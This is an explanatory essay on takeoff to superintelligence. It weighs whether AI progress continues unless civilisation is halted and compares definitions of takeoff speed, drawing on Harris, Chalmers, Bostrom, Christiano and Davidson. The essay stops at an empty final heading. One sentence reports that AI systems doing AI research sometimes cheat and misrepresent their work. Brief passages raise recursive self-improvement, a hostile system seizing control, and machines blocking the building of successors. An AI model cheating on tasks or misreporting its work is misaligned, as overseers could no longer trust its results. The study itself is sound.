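# Fast takeoff to superintelligence, and whether AI will keep advancing unless civilisation is halted or destroyed

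## Two claims about where AI is going

In his June 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris compared humanity's position on artificial intelligence (AI) to standing before two doors. Behind the first, progress in building intelligent machines stops and never restarts. Harris argued that intelligence and automation are so valuable that people will keep improving them if they can, so "something would have to destroy civilization as we know it" to stop progress for good, such as a full-scale nuclear war, a global pandemic or an asteroid impact. Behind the second door, people keep improving their machines until the machines are smarter than people and begin to improve themselves.

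Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests a higher bar, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, and a fast takeoff is one too short for society to respond while it is happening.

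Harris's doors concern whether superintelligence arrives. The continued-progress claim is that machine intelligence will keep advancing past the human level unless civilisation is halted or destroyed. Harris made this claim a year before the talk in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), writing that better computers will keep coming "unless we destroy ourselves or meet our end some other way". The image of the doors goes further, because it leaves out the possibility that a healthy civilisation sees superintelligence coming and decides against it. It implies the two-outcome claim, that superintelligence and civilisational collapse are the only lasting outcomes, so a deliberate halt cannot last. Agreeing with Harris about the doors does not settle how fast the last stretch to superintelligence would go.

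### How developers build AI models and improve them

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with more than 100 expert contributors. In the next stage, post-training, developers refine the model on chosen material or reward it for good outputs, such as a correct mathematical answer, which a program can check.

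Running the finished model also takes chips. Developers have made large gains by letting models use more computation per answer, so that they write out intermediate steps first. Developers can also connect a model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and planning software. The result is an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

Compute means the computing hardware and processing that developers use to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. Bengio and colleagues report that research and development takes the bulk of AI companies' spending on compute.

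A company can therefore improve its models in two ways. It can get more chips, which lets it train a larger network on more examples, or it can find a better method and get more out of the chips it has. If a new method halves the compute a model needs, the company can train the same model at half the cost, or run twice as many copies on the same machines. OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, is probably an example of better methods. It outperformed the company's earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI likely used less compute to train it.

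More training compute and better algorithms have both contributed a lot to AI progress. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, and that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. Together, these gains are equivalent to the largest training runs growing ten- to thirtyfold every year. The range for algorithms is wide because the data are thin, so the combined figure is rough.

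Software improvements can help AI developers sooner than hardware improvements. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) count algorithms, code, training data and the organisation of research as software. A company can use a model with better software in its own research almost at once. Better or more plentiful hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction that take years. So if AI systems take over the research that improves AI, the effects should show up in software first.

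### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of machines taking over that research is older than nearly all of this technology. The statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and guessed, fairly accurately, that it would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers leaves out this condition when quoting the passage, while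 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge keeps it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

Chalmers spells out the steps in Good's brief argument. Suppose people build a machine that is better than any person at designing machines. It can then design a machine more intelligent than the best that people could design. Because people designed this first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each new machine, so if every machine does what it is capable of doing, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

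Chalmers points out that the argument requires intelligence to be measurable and comparable between systems, and some people deny that it is. The phrase "any man" also refers to a single person, whereas a leading AI company employs thousands of researchers. A machine could outdo each of them without outdoing the company, unless there were enough copies of the machine. The argument also doesn't establish how fast machines would improve. Each generation could bring a smaller improvement than the last, or take longer to build, and machines would still keep getting more intelligent.

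Recursive self-improvement is the general name for the loop Good had in mind, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion more narrowly, as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress in which AI compresses years of advances into months or less. By their definition, a slow loop would be recursive self-improvement but not an intelligence explosion.

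By December 2026, parts of the loop are running. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, and that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, though they sometimes cheat and misrepresent their work. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code in a language that lets a computer verify every step.

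### Arrival without speed, and speed without arrival

Harris said his argument did not depend on the speed of progress. "Any progress is enough to get us into the end zone", he told the audience, adding that neither exponential growth nor Moore's law, the regular doubling of the computing power on a chip, had to continue as long as people kept making progress. In the same talk, he imagined a machine no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT but about a million times faster, which would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week. That figure describes how fast the finished machine would think. It makes a fast takeoff easier to believe in, but people could still take a century of slow progress to build such a machine.

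The historian Michael Bess is closer to the gradual version. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) writes that it would be welcome if humankind had the wisdom to keep postponing very powerful machines until it could guarantee their safety, but the historical record gives him little reason to count on it. Without effective regulation, he expects "a gradual, messy series of innovations" that slowly blurs the boundaries of narrow AI, the kind that handles only one sort of task. This describes progress towards human-level AI, and a rapid advance to superintelligence could still follow. But anyone who expects the same gradual, messy progress to continue past the human level believes that superintelligence will arrive without a fast takeoff.

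For a view that combines arrival with great speed, there is an argument that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996 and that Chalmers quotes. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI systems of human ability take over the research. The first doubling takes them two years. They now run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one calendar year, the next takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total is

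2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. Physics rules out the infinity, as Chalmers notes, though he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits. He also notes that this is an explosion of speed, which is logically independent of Good's explosion of intelligence: machines could get faster without getting cleverer, or the reverse. Yudkowsky expected all this by 2021 and later dropped both the estimate and the argument from hardware trends.

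When human-level AI will arrive is a separate question from how quickly superintelligence will follow, so one can expect the first to take a long time and the second to come soon after. Good thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He also thought it reasonable to suppose that superintelligence might come within years of AI that had passed the human level.

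Views on speed and views on arrival are easier to compare when the claim about speed is stated as a conditional: *if* AI reaches roughly the human level and development continues, superintelligence will follow too quickly for society to respond. A person can accept that and still doubt that anyone will ever build superintelligence. Accepting or rejecting each claim therefore gives four positions.

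| | Takeoff would be fast | Takeoff would be slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence will come unless civilisation is halted or destroyed** | Yudkowsky's argument of 1996, as Chalmers reports it: each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last | The "gradual, messy" progress that Bess expects, if it carries on past the human level |
| **Superintelligence may never come, even if civilisation survives** | A position that Chalmers leaves open: superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI, but people could prevent it | A levelling-off like that of airliner speeds, from a scenario in Bengio and colleagues |

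The bottom left-hand position is consistent. Chalmers attaches "absent defeaters" to every step of his argument. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A disaster such as nuclear war would be one of Harris's catastrophes, but disinclination and active prevention need no catastrophe. People might decide that superintelligence was a bad idea and block the research, and Chalmers says that nothing internal to AI can exclude this. Someone could even hold that takeoff would be fast and for that reason want governments to stop it from starting. Chan and colleagues lean some way in this direction. They think an intelligence explosion may be near and ask policymakers to develop ways to pace and constrain one, but they do not say that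 the world could do without superintelligence for good.

The bottom right-hand position does not require anyone to make a decision. Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, ranging from a stall to an acceleration. In the stall, larger training runs bring diminishing returns, investment falls, or researchers find no major new algorithm. The scenarios stop at 2030 and rest on evidence from before December 2025, so they cannot establish a permanent limit. The research results of 2026 also do not look like a stall. The historical comparison is still useful to set beside Harris's doors. The speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because of practical limitations, not a war or an asteroid.

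## The argument that progress continues unless civilisation ends

Airliners stopped getting faster without any catastrophe, so anyone who makes the continued-progress claim needs a reason to think that AI will not level off in the same way. Harris told his audience that people who doubt superintelligence must reject at least one of three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that human beings are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, fill in steps that Harris skips. Put together, the argument is:

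1. Intelligence is information processing in physical systems, so machines can have it.
2. Intelligence far beyond the best human minds is physically possible.
3. A series of steps leads from today's machines to superintelligence, and each step is feasible for whoever has taken the one before.
4. People, or the machines they build, will go on taking these steps as long as they are able to.
5. So unless something halts or destroys civilisation, superintelligence will eventually exist.

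Harris never states premise 3, and the argument fails without it.

### Whether there is a path to superintelligence

Harris supports premise 1 with the human brain, which consists of atoms and can think flexibly about almost anything, so he concludes that matter can do this. Chalmers gives two arguments that people can deliberately build something that thinks this way. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine whose parts obey physical laws, and a close enough simulation of it would reproduce human-level behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

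The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus have argued that no computation can reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that his argument doesn't require a conventional computer. If the brain relies on an unusual quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers could in principle build a machine that uses the same process. Chalmers also measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so his argument doesn't depend on whether such a machine would be conscious. The remaining objection is that a nonphysical mind steers the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter settled.

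To support premise 2, Harris asks his audience to picture a line of increasing intelligence, with a chicken at one end, ordinary people further along, and the mathematician John von Neumann a little beyond them. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that the line continues far past von Neumann. Chalmers says it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to hit an upper limit.

The path from human-level AI to something slightly better is harder to establish. Chalmers says it requires people to have built the human-level AI by a method they can extend. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not such a method, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is one, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. It was one of several routes Chalmers considered in 2010, but today's leading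 systems all come from it, so this part of his argument is stronger now.

After that, everything depends on how large the later steps are. Harris's remark that any progress is enough holds for steady progress, but progress can go on forever and still approach a ceiling. Chalmers describes a case in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Multiplying the gains gives

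1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

Every machine in this sequence is more intelligent than the last, and none is ever more than about 21% above the starting point.

To rule this out, Chalmers needs his proportionality thesis, which holds that when a designer becomes more intelligent, its ability to design intelligent systems improves in proportion. He calls it the most crucial assumption in the last stage of his argument. His evidence is that small differences between people can make large differences to what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while the average person invents nothing comparable. This is suggestive, but it compares two people at one moment and is weak evidence about the hundredth generation of machines. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), a reply to Chalmers and to Bostrom's later work, calls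 the growth assumptions scientifically implausible.

### Bostrom's conjecture and his four futures

Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture concerns technology in general. It states that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", provided that scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, he returned to the idea in 2014, in his book *Superintelligence* and in a talk.

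He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. The space in the box represents the capabilities that technology could provide. Where people pour determines which corners fill first, but the whole box fills if they keep pouring. Work in surrounding areas helps a neglected technology, because either someone finds an indirect route to the same capability, or better instruments and understanding make the neglected route take very little effort.

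Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that people would never achieve it, even with endless effort. Or it might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, while continuing other research. The second case would include a civilisation that bans superintelligence but carries on with medicine, physics and ordinary software. If the conjecture is true, such a ban gets harder to keep, because the permitted research keeps making superintelligence easier to develop.

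The sand analogy illustrates this but doesn't prove it. Sand falls into every corner by itself, but somebody has to decide to build a machine. Bostrom himself says that obtaining a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it. A civilisation could know how to build a superintelligence and never build one, so the conjecture could be true even if superintelligence never exists.

He then sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. In a plateau, technology levels off for good, either near the present level or somewhat above it. In posthumanity, technology or the economy advances far enough to radically change the human condition.

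Bostrom doubts that either repeated collapse or a plateau would last forever. Collapse could recur endlessly only if its cause were powerful enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that tried to prevent it, yet never powerful enough to kill everyone. He sees no physical law that would keep technology at a plateau, and if progress required many feasible steps, it would only take longer. Difficulty would stop progress permanently only if the work couldn't be divided into such steps, as with an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that people could neither build by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts. Even then, he argues, barriers of this kind would have to block every technology that leads to posthumanity, including biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI.

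That reply is weaker when the subject is superintelligence, because there are many ways to become posthuman and some do not require it. If medicine let people keep the mortality rate of a 20-year-old, Bostrom calculates, they would live about a thousand years on average, and their society might count as posthuman even if no machine were more intelligent than people. So a barrier that affected only AI would not prevent posthumanity, but it could prevent superintelligence, unless longer-lived and perhaps cleverer people eventually found a way round it.

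### What counts as halting

The claim that AI will keep advancing unless civilisation is halted or destroyed depends heavily on what "halted" means. If an international ban counts as halting, a successful ban is no counterexample, because the claim already makes an exception for it. The claim then comes close to saying that progress continues unless it stops. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present his argument as a talk, makes a similar complaint on the website of the think tank IEET. He takes Chalmers's phrase "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way.

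Chalmers anticipates this complaint in his written version. He says the conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, so he limits defeaters to things that stop intelligent systems from *using* a capacity they have. If people lack the capacity to build superintelligence, or if returns diminish as in the 21% example, his conclusion is false and the exception for defeaters does not apply. He is therefore still claiming something, namely that nothing about intelligence itself prevents superintelligence.

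Chalmers classes wars and resource shortages as situational defeaters, and disinclination and active prevention as motivational ones. Shortages complicate his definition, because most feedback loops in nature eventually stop for lack of energy or something similar, and he admits that the line between lacking a capacity and being unable to use it is blurry. If AI levelled off because the next step needed more electricity than the world could generate, he could count this as a defeater and keep his claim, though anyone watching would say that AI had reached a plateau. Pigliucci's complaint has some force here. Chalmers does, however, think it likely that foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of machines.

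Now suppose that only destruction counts as halting. A successful ban would then refute the claim, so its defenders have to show that no ban can last. This is the two-outcome claim, and it needs a premise that the numbered argument lacks:

*No civilisation that is able to build superintelligence can refrain from building it forever.*

Harris assumes something like this when he says that the train has left the station and "there's no brake to pull". His reason is that people want what intelligence can bring, such as cures for Alzheimer's disease and cancer. He also expects companies and governments to see themselves as in a race. These are reasons to expect strong pressure to continue, but they don't establish that the pressure will always be enough to keep progress going.

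Chalmers does not accept the extra premise. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, although he says it is "not obvious" that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. That is a reason for one country not to stop alone, but it leaves open whether several countries could stop together. Chalmers also mentions a possibility that Harris overlooks, which is that machines somewhat more intelligent than people might decline to build their successors and might prevent other machines from doing so. They might decline because people designed them that way or because they saw that building successors was not in their interests.

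Bostrom makes the most careful case for the extra premise by setting out what a deliberate plateau would require. Unwillingness to continue would have to become strong enough to overcome the present momentum of research. The decision to stop would have to apply everywhere, with no country or underground movement carrying on, and last for tens of thousands of years. Whatever achieved this could not itself transform the human condition, as worldwide surveillance or mind-control technology might.

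That last requirement matters for Bostrom's question but not for the two-outcome claim. A world government that watched every computer on Earth might have left the human condition behind, in his terms, without building a superintelligence. So three of the obstacles he lists to a deliberate plateau also apply to a halt on AI. They are large, but Bostrom presents them as challenges that an explanation of a plateau would have to meet, and he doesn't claim to prove that none could.

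### How long is "eventually"?

In *On Inevitability*, the software engineer Fernando Borretti (2026) objects that the word "inevitable" covers the entire future of humanity, which is long enough that almost anything will happen. He notes that human extinction is also inevitable, if only because of thermodynamics. He replaces the word with "*n*-inevitable", meaning inevitable within *n* years. Specifying a period shows why it is a mistake to infer that people might as well build superintelligence now because it will come some day. Borretti compares this inference to saying "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?"

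Harris does not make that inference. He wanted something like a Manhattan Project for AI safety, and said that its purpose would not be to build superintelligence "because I think we'll inevitably do that". Borretti thinks it is a mistake to assume that superintelligence will be built. He argues that people who are certain it is coming look for ways to survive it and never consider preventing it.

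A claim about what will happen within *n* years, such as by 2036 if *n* = 10, is also easier to test. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at some engineering within a few years without changing dramatically in nature. Patel and Lambert forecast what will happen, while Borretti asks whether anyone could prevent it. Patel could be right about 2030 even if governments have the power to stop superintelligence but don't use it.

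Borretti denies that superintelligence is 10-inevitable, because very few people can advance the frontier. He counts effectively two frontier companies, both in the same city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars and have little political power to resist regulation. That count is low, since it omits DeepMind, which he himself names as one of the places these researchers move between, and he also says that China is in the race. Even so, because the technology needs such rare resources, a few governments could delay it for a decade if they wanted to. It is therefore too strong to call superintelligence inevitable at *n* = 10, though one could argue that it is likely.

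His reason is much weaker at *n* = 100. At the low end of the estimate from Bengio and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency doubles each year, so after ten years a developer could reach the same ability with about a thousandth of the compute. A halt might slow the research behind these gains, but if they continued at close to this rate, many more groups could attempt what only a few can today.

People who expect a natural limit also have more to explain over a century, because that leaves time for a great many attempts. Bostrom suggests that anyone who doubts a technology will ever arrive should ask whether the doubt is about feasibility or only about timing: "Not even in 50 years? 200 years? 10,000 years?"

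How long a deliberate halt lasts depends on how likely it is to fail each year. If that chance is a constant *p*, the probability that the halt is still in force after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The values of *p* below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one.

| Chance that the halt fails in any one year | Still in force after 10 years | After 100 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
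| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

A halt with a 1% chance of failing each year would probably last a decade but probably not a century. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance each year is far too high for a halt meant to last 10,000 years. Bostrom makes this point about any civilisation within a narrow band of development, which is certain to leave the band eventually unless its chance of leaving shrinks towards zero fast enough.

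A halt might still last forever if its chance of failing shrinks fast enough. Suppose a halt has a 10% chance of failing in its first century, 5% in its second, 2.5% in its third, and so on. The probability that it never fails is then about 81%. Each century of restraint would have to make the next one more secure. Bostrom thinks complete stasis could last in this way, for example under a very stable political system with much greater powers of surveillance.

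At *n* = 10,000, the chance of destruction also accumulates, just as the chance of a breakthrough does. Bostrom quotes the philosopher John Leslie, who put the probability that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30%, based partly on a controversial argument. Spread evenly, that is about 0.07% a year, which would leave humanity less than one chance in a thousand of surviving 10,000 years. Bostrom gives reasons to expect the risk to fall, such as settlements in space, so we can't confidently extend Leslie's figure that far. Over such a long period, the claim mainly implies that a world with neither superintelligence nor destruction is unlikely to last, and it leaves open which of the two comes first.

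### Why speed may not matter, and where it does

Harris argues that a distant arrival date for superintelligence is no reason to relax. AI researchers try to reassure people by saying it is 50 or 100 years away, but he calls this a non sequitur, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build it safely. His point complements Borretti's, which is that superintelligence's eventual arrival is no reason to hurry.

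Harris goes too far, though, when he says that the rate of progress doesn't matter. It doesn't matter if nothing interrupts the work, but his own claim makes an exception for interruptions, and slower progress leaves more time for one. If the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe is 0.1% each year, the chance of avoiding one is 98% over a 20-year path to superintelligence and 37% over a 1,000-year path. Slow progress also gives people longer to change their minds.

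In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) writes that nearly every discussion of AI safety he comes across is about whether recursive self-improvement is near, and whether to slow AI down before it causes an intelligence explosion. He is increasingly sceptical that this is the right discussion to have. He summarises the arguments of the writer Ramez Naam, among others. Naam thinks an explosion is not imminent because AI can automate only short pieces of AI research and because faster progress will take exponentially more compute and money. Even if Naam is right, superintelligence could still arrive, later and at greater expense. Only returns that diminish as severely as in the 21% example would prevent it altogether.

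In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a cluster of beliefs common among people who work on AI safety: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each belief, he says, combines a claim about the direction of AI with a claim about the speed and scale of the change. Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but he thinks even their best arguments challenge only the claims about speed and scale, showing at most that these changes will be slower, more uneven and less powerful than believers expect.

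Superintelligence may never come if Williams's sceptics are right about scale, because a system that is brilliant at some things and mediocre at others doesn't greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all domains. If they are right only about speed, it comes later. Lambert goes further and disputes the direction of progress, which he expects to be rapid but not to lead to general superintelligence.

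Anyone arguing that superintelligence is coming must therefore rule out three other possibilities. First, AI could level off, because of a natural limit or because the next step costs too much. Second, civilisation could collapse. The claim allows for a permanent collapse, and a collapse followed by recovery only postpones the question, unless the cycle repeats forever. Third, people could choose to stop. If they succeeded, the two-outcome claim would be false, but the continued-progress claim could still hold if a deliberate halt counts as an exception.

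## What counts as a fast takeoff

People who disagree about takeoff speed are sometimes timing different events, because the three common definitions have different start and end points.

### Three definitions

The oldest of the three definitions is in *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion*, a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In it, takeoff begins when a machine reaches the "human baseline", meaning what a representative adult could do in 2014 with the information and technology then available in developed countries. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries.

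Bostrom connects these categories to what people could do in the time available. Over decades, governments could negotiate treaties, train new experts and try one approach after another. Over months or years, they could use existing institutions and security systems but not develop new ones. Over hours, they could rely only on earlier preparations. A three-month takeoff is therefore moderate on his scale, though it could easily be too short for society to respond.

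In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that uses only economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely, but Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

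Either doubling would be much faster than the most recent one, which took 19 years and ended in 2019. The research group AI Impacts looked for past cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The only ones it found were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, probably, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution was therefore slow by Christiano's test.

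The third definition comes from Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised doing so. "Automate" means that there are also enough chips to run enough copies to replace the people now doing the work.

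Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. His simulations give a median takeoff of about three years, with a tenth under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5.

| | Clock starts | Clock stops | What decides the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | A machine matches a representative adult | A machine vastly exceeds all humanity combined | Calendar time |
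| Christiano | No AI milestone | First one-year doubling of world output | Whether a four-year doubling came first |
| Davidson | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate all of them | Calendar time |

Davidson's three-year median is for a period that ends roughly when takeoff begins by Bostrom's definition. He chose this earlier period because he thinks the main disagreement is about how quickly AI will get from being hugely useful to being as capable as people. His best guess is that the next stage, from human-level AI to AI that very significantly surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, will take less than a year.

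### The three definitions applied to one trajectory

Suppose AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2030 and all of them in January 2036. That month, one system reaches Bostrom's human baseline, and nine days later it is strongly superintelligent. Governments let it into the economy one industry at a time. World output doubles between January 2036 and January 2040, then doubles again during 2040.

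This takeoff was fast by Bostrom's definition, because AI went from human level to superintelligence in nine days. By Davidson's measure, the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, it took six years, about twice his median estimate. It was slow by Christiano's definition, because world output doubled over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

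If governments instead keep AI out of the economy until January 2040, and output grows by 3% a year until then and doubles during 2040, the takeoff now counts as fast under Christiano's test. The other two results do not change, because the machines are the same.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his study, Davidson distinguishes the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of its impact. Regulation or a shortage of equipment could spread the impact of a sudden advance over decades. The impact could also be more sudden than the advance, for example if regulators kept AI out of the economy until a hostile system took control by force. He thinks impact is probably more important than capabilities but harder to forecast.

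Changes in AI can also fail to show up in world output at all. In Davidson's growth model, an unlimited supply of machine thinking raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed, because goods such as houses also require physical inputs.

Steady progress can look abrupt in the same statistics. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 1% of output and quadruples every year, while the other 99% stands still. Total output then goes from 100 to 103, 115, 163 and 355. It more than doubles in the fourth year, and it did not double over any earlier four-year period, so this counts as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test even though the AI part grew at a constant rate.

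### Speed, jumps and concentration

A discontinuity is a jump off the existing trend. A technology that improves by 1% a year, leaps by 20% in one year and then returns to 1% has had a discontinuity, but it will still take decades to change much. A technology that doubles every week improves extremely fast without any discontinuity. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which is continuous from one millimetre to the next but still very steep.

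Many people use "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one, partly because of Christiano. Another LessWrong post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, objects that a smooth takeoff could take less calendar time than an abrupt one. The word can mislead even under Christiano's own test. If world output doubles in eight years, then in four, two, one, half a year, and so on, the takeoff counts as slow because the four-year doubling precedes the one-year doubling. But all the doublings after the one-year doubling, however many there are, fit into one more year.

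Concentration is about whether one project pulls ahead of the rest of the world. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book on his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson finds it plausible that machines will eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people and that they may greatly speed up economic growth. But he doubts there will be a "local explosion", in which a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources goes within weeks from being weaker than one person to being able to take over the world. That project would have to improve software faster than everyone else put together, and Hanson sees no reason why it could.

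A faster takeoff makes concentration of power more likely. Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies, including the atomic bomb and satellite launchers, and found that the second superpower to acquire each one was between one and 60 months behind the first. If takeoff lasts only days, the leading project will probably finish before any other starts.

A longer takeoff can also produce a single winner. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. Each project needs nine months to reach the "crossover", after which the AI system does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. But if all the leading companies could use one another's improvements, the whole field might take off within weeks with nobody far in front.

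### Growth curves

Arguments for a fast takeoff often depend on the shape of the growth curve. Here are four curves that all start at 1.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: add 1 each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential: double each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Faster than exponential: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, … | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 |
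| Hyperbolic: 5 ÷ (5 − year) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 | no value |

The hyperbolic curve is below even the straight line until year 4. It then reaches 50 at year 4.9 and 500 at year 4.99, and it passes every finite number before year 5, where it has a vertical asymptote. Its first doubling takes 2½ years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The third curve also grows faster than any exponential, but it has a finite value in every year.

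Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years if intelligence doubles every two years. He says this is why hyperbolic growth is the most common model of an intelligence explosion, and his main example is an illustration by Bostrom.

Bostrom treats the rate at which intelligence grows as the design effort going into a system divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. Suppose that a constant human effort, *c*, doubles the system's intelligence, *I*, every 18 months. For constant effort to produce steady doubling, recalcitrance must fall as intelligence rises, in proportion to 1/*I*. This gives

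d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*,

which is exponential growth. Now let the system work on itself, with an effort equal to its intelligence. The equation becomes

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*.

At the crossover, the system contributes as much effort as everyone else. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Solving the equation gives a tenfold increase about 15.5 months after the crossover and a hundredfold one after 17.7. Thorstad reports a thousandfold increase within 17.9 months and an infinite one at 18.

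Few organisations are anywhere near a crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast.

An 18-month takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition. He also says that the example is only an illustration, and that with constant recalcitrance the same feedback would produce exponential growth. The example therefore reaches infinity because it assumes that recalcitrance falls. Bostrom bases this assumption loosely on the historical growth of computing power, which supports it if roughly constant effort produced that growth. But effort was not constant, at least for chips. Thorstad cites research showing that the productivity of semiconductor research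 fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that enormous increases in labour and capital made up the difference.

### Why nobody takes the infinity literally

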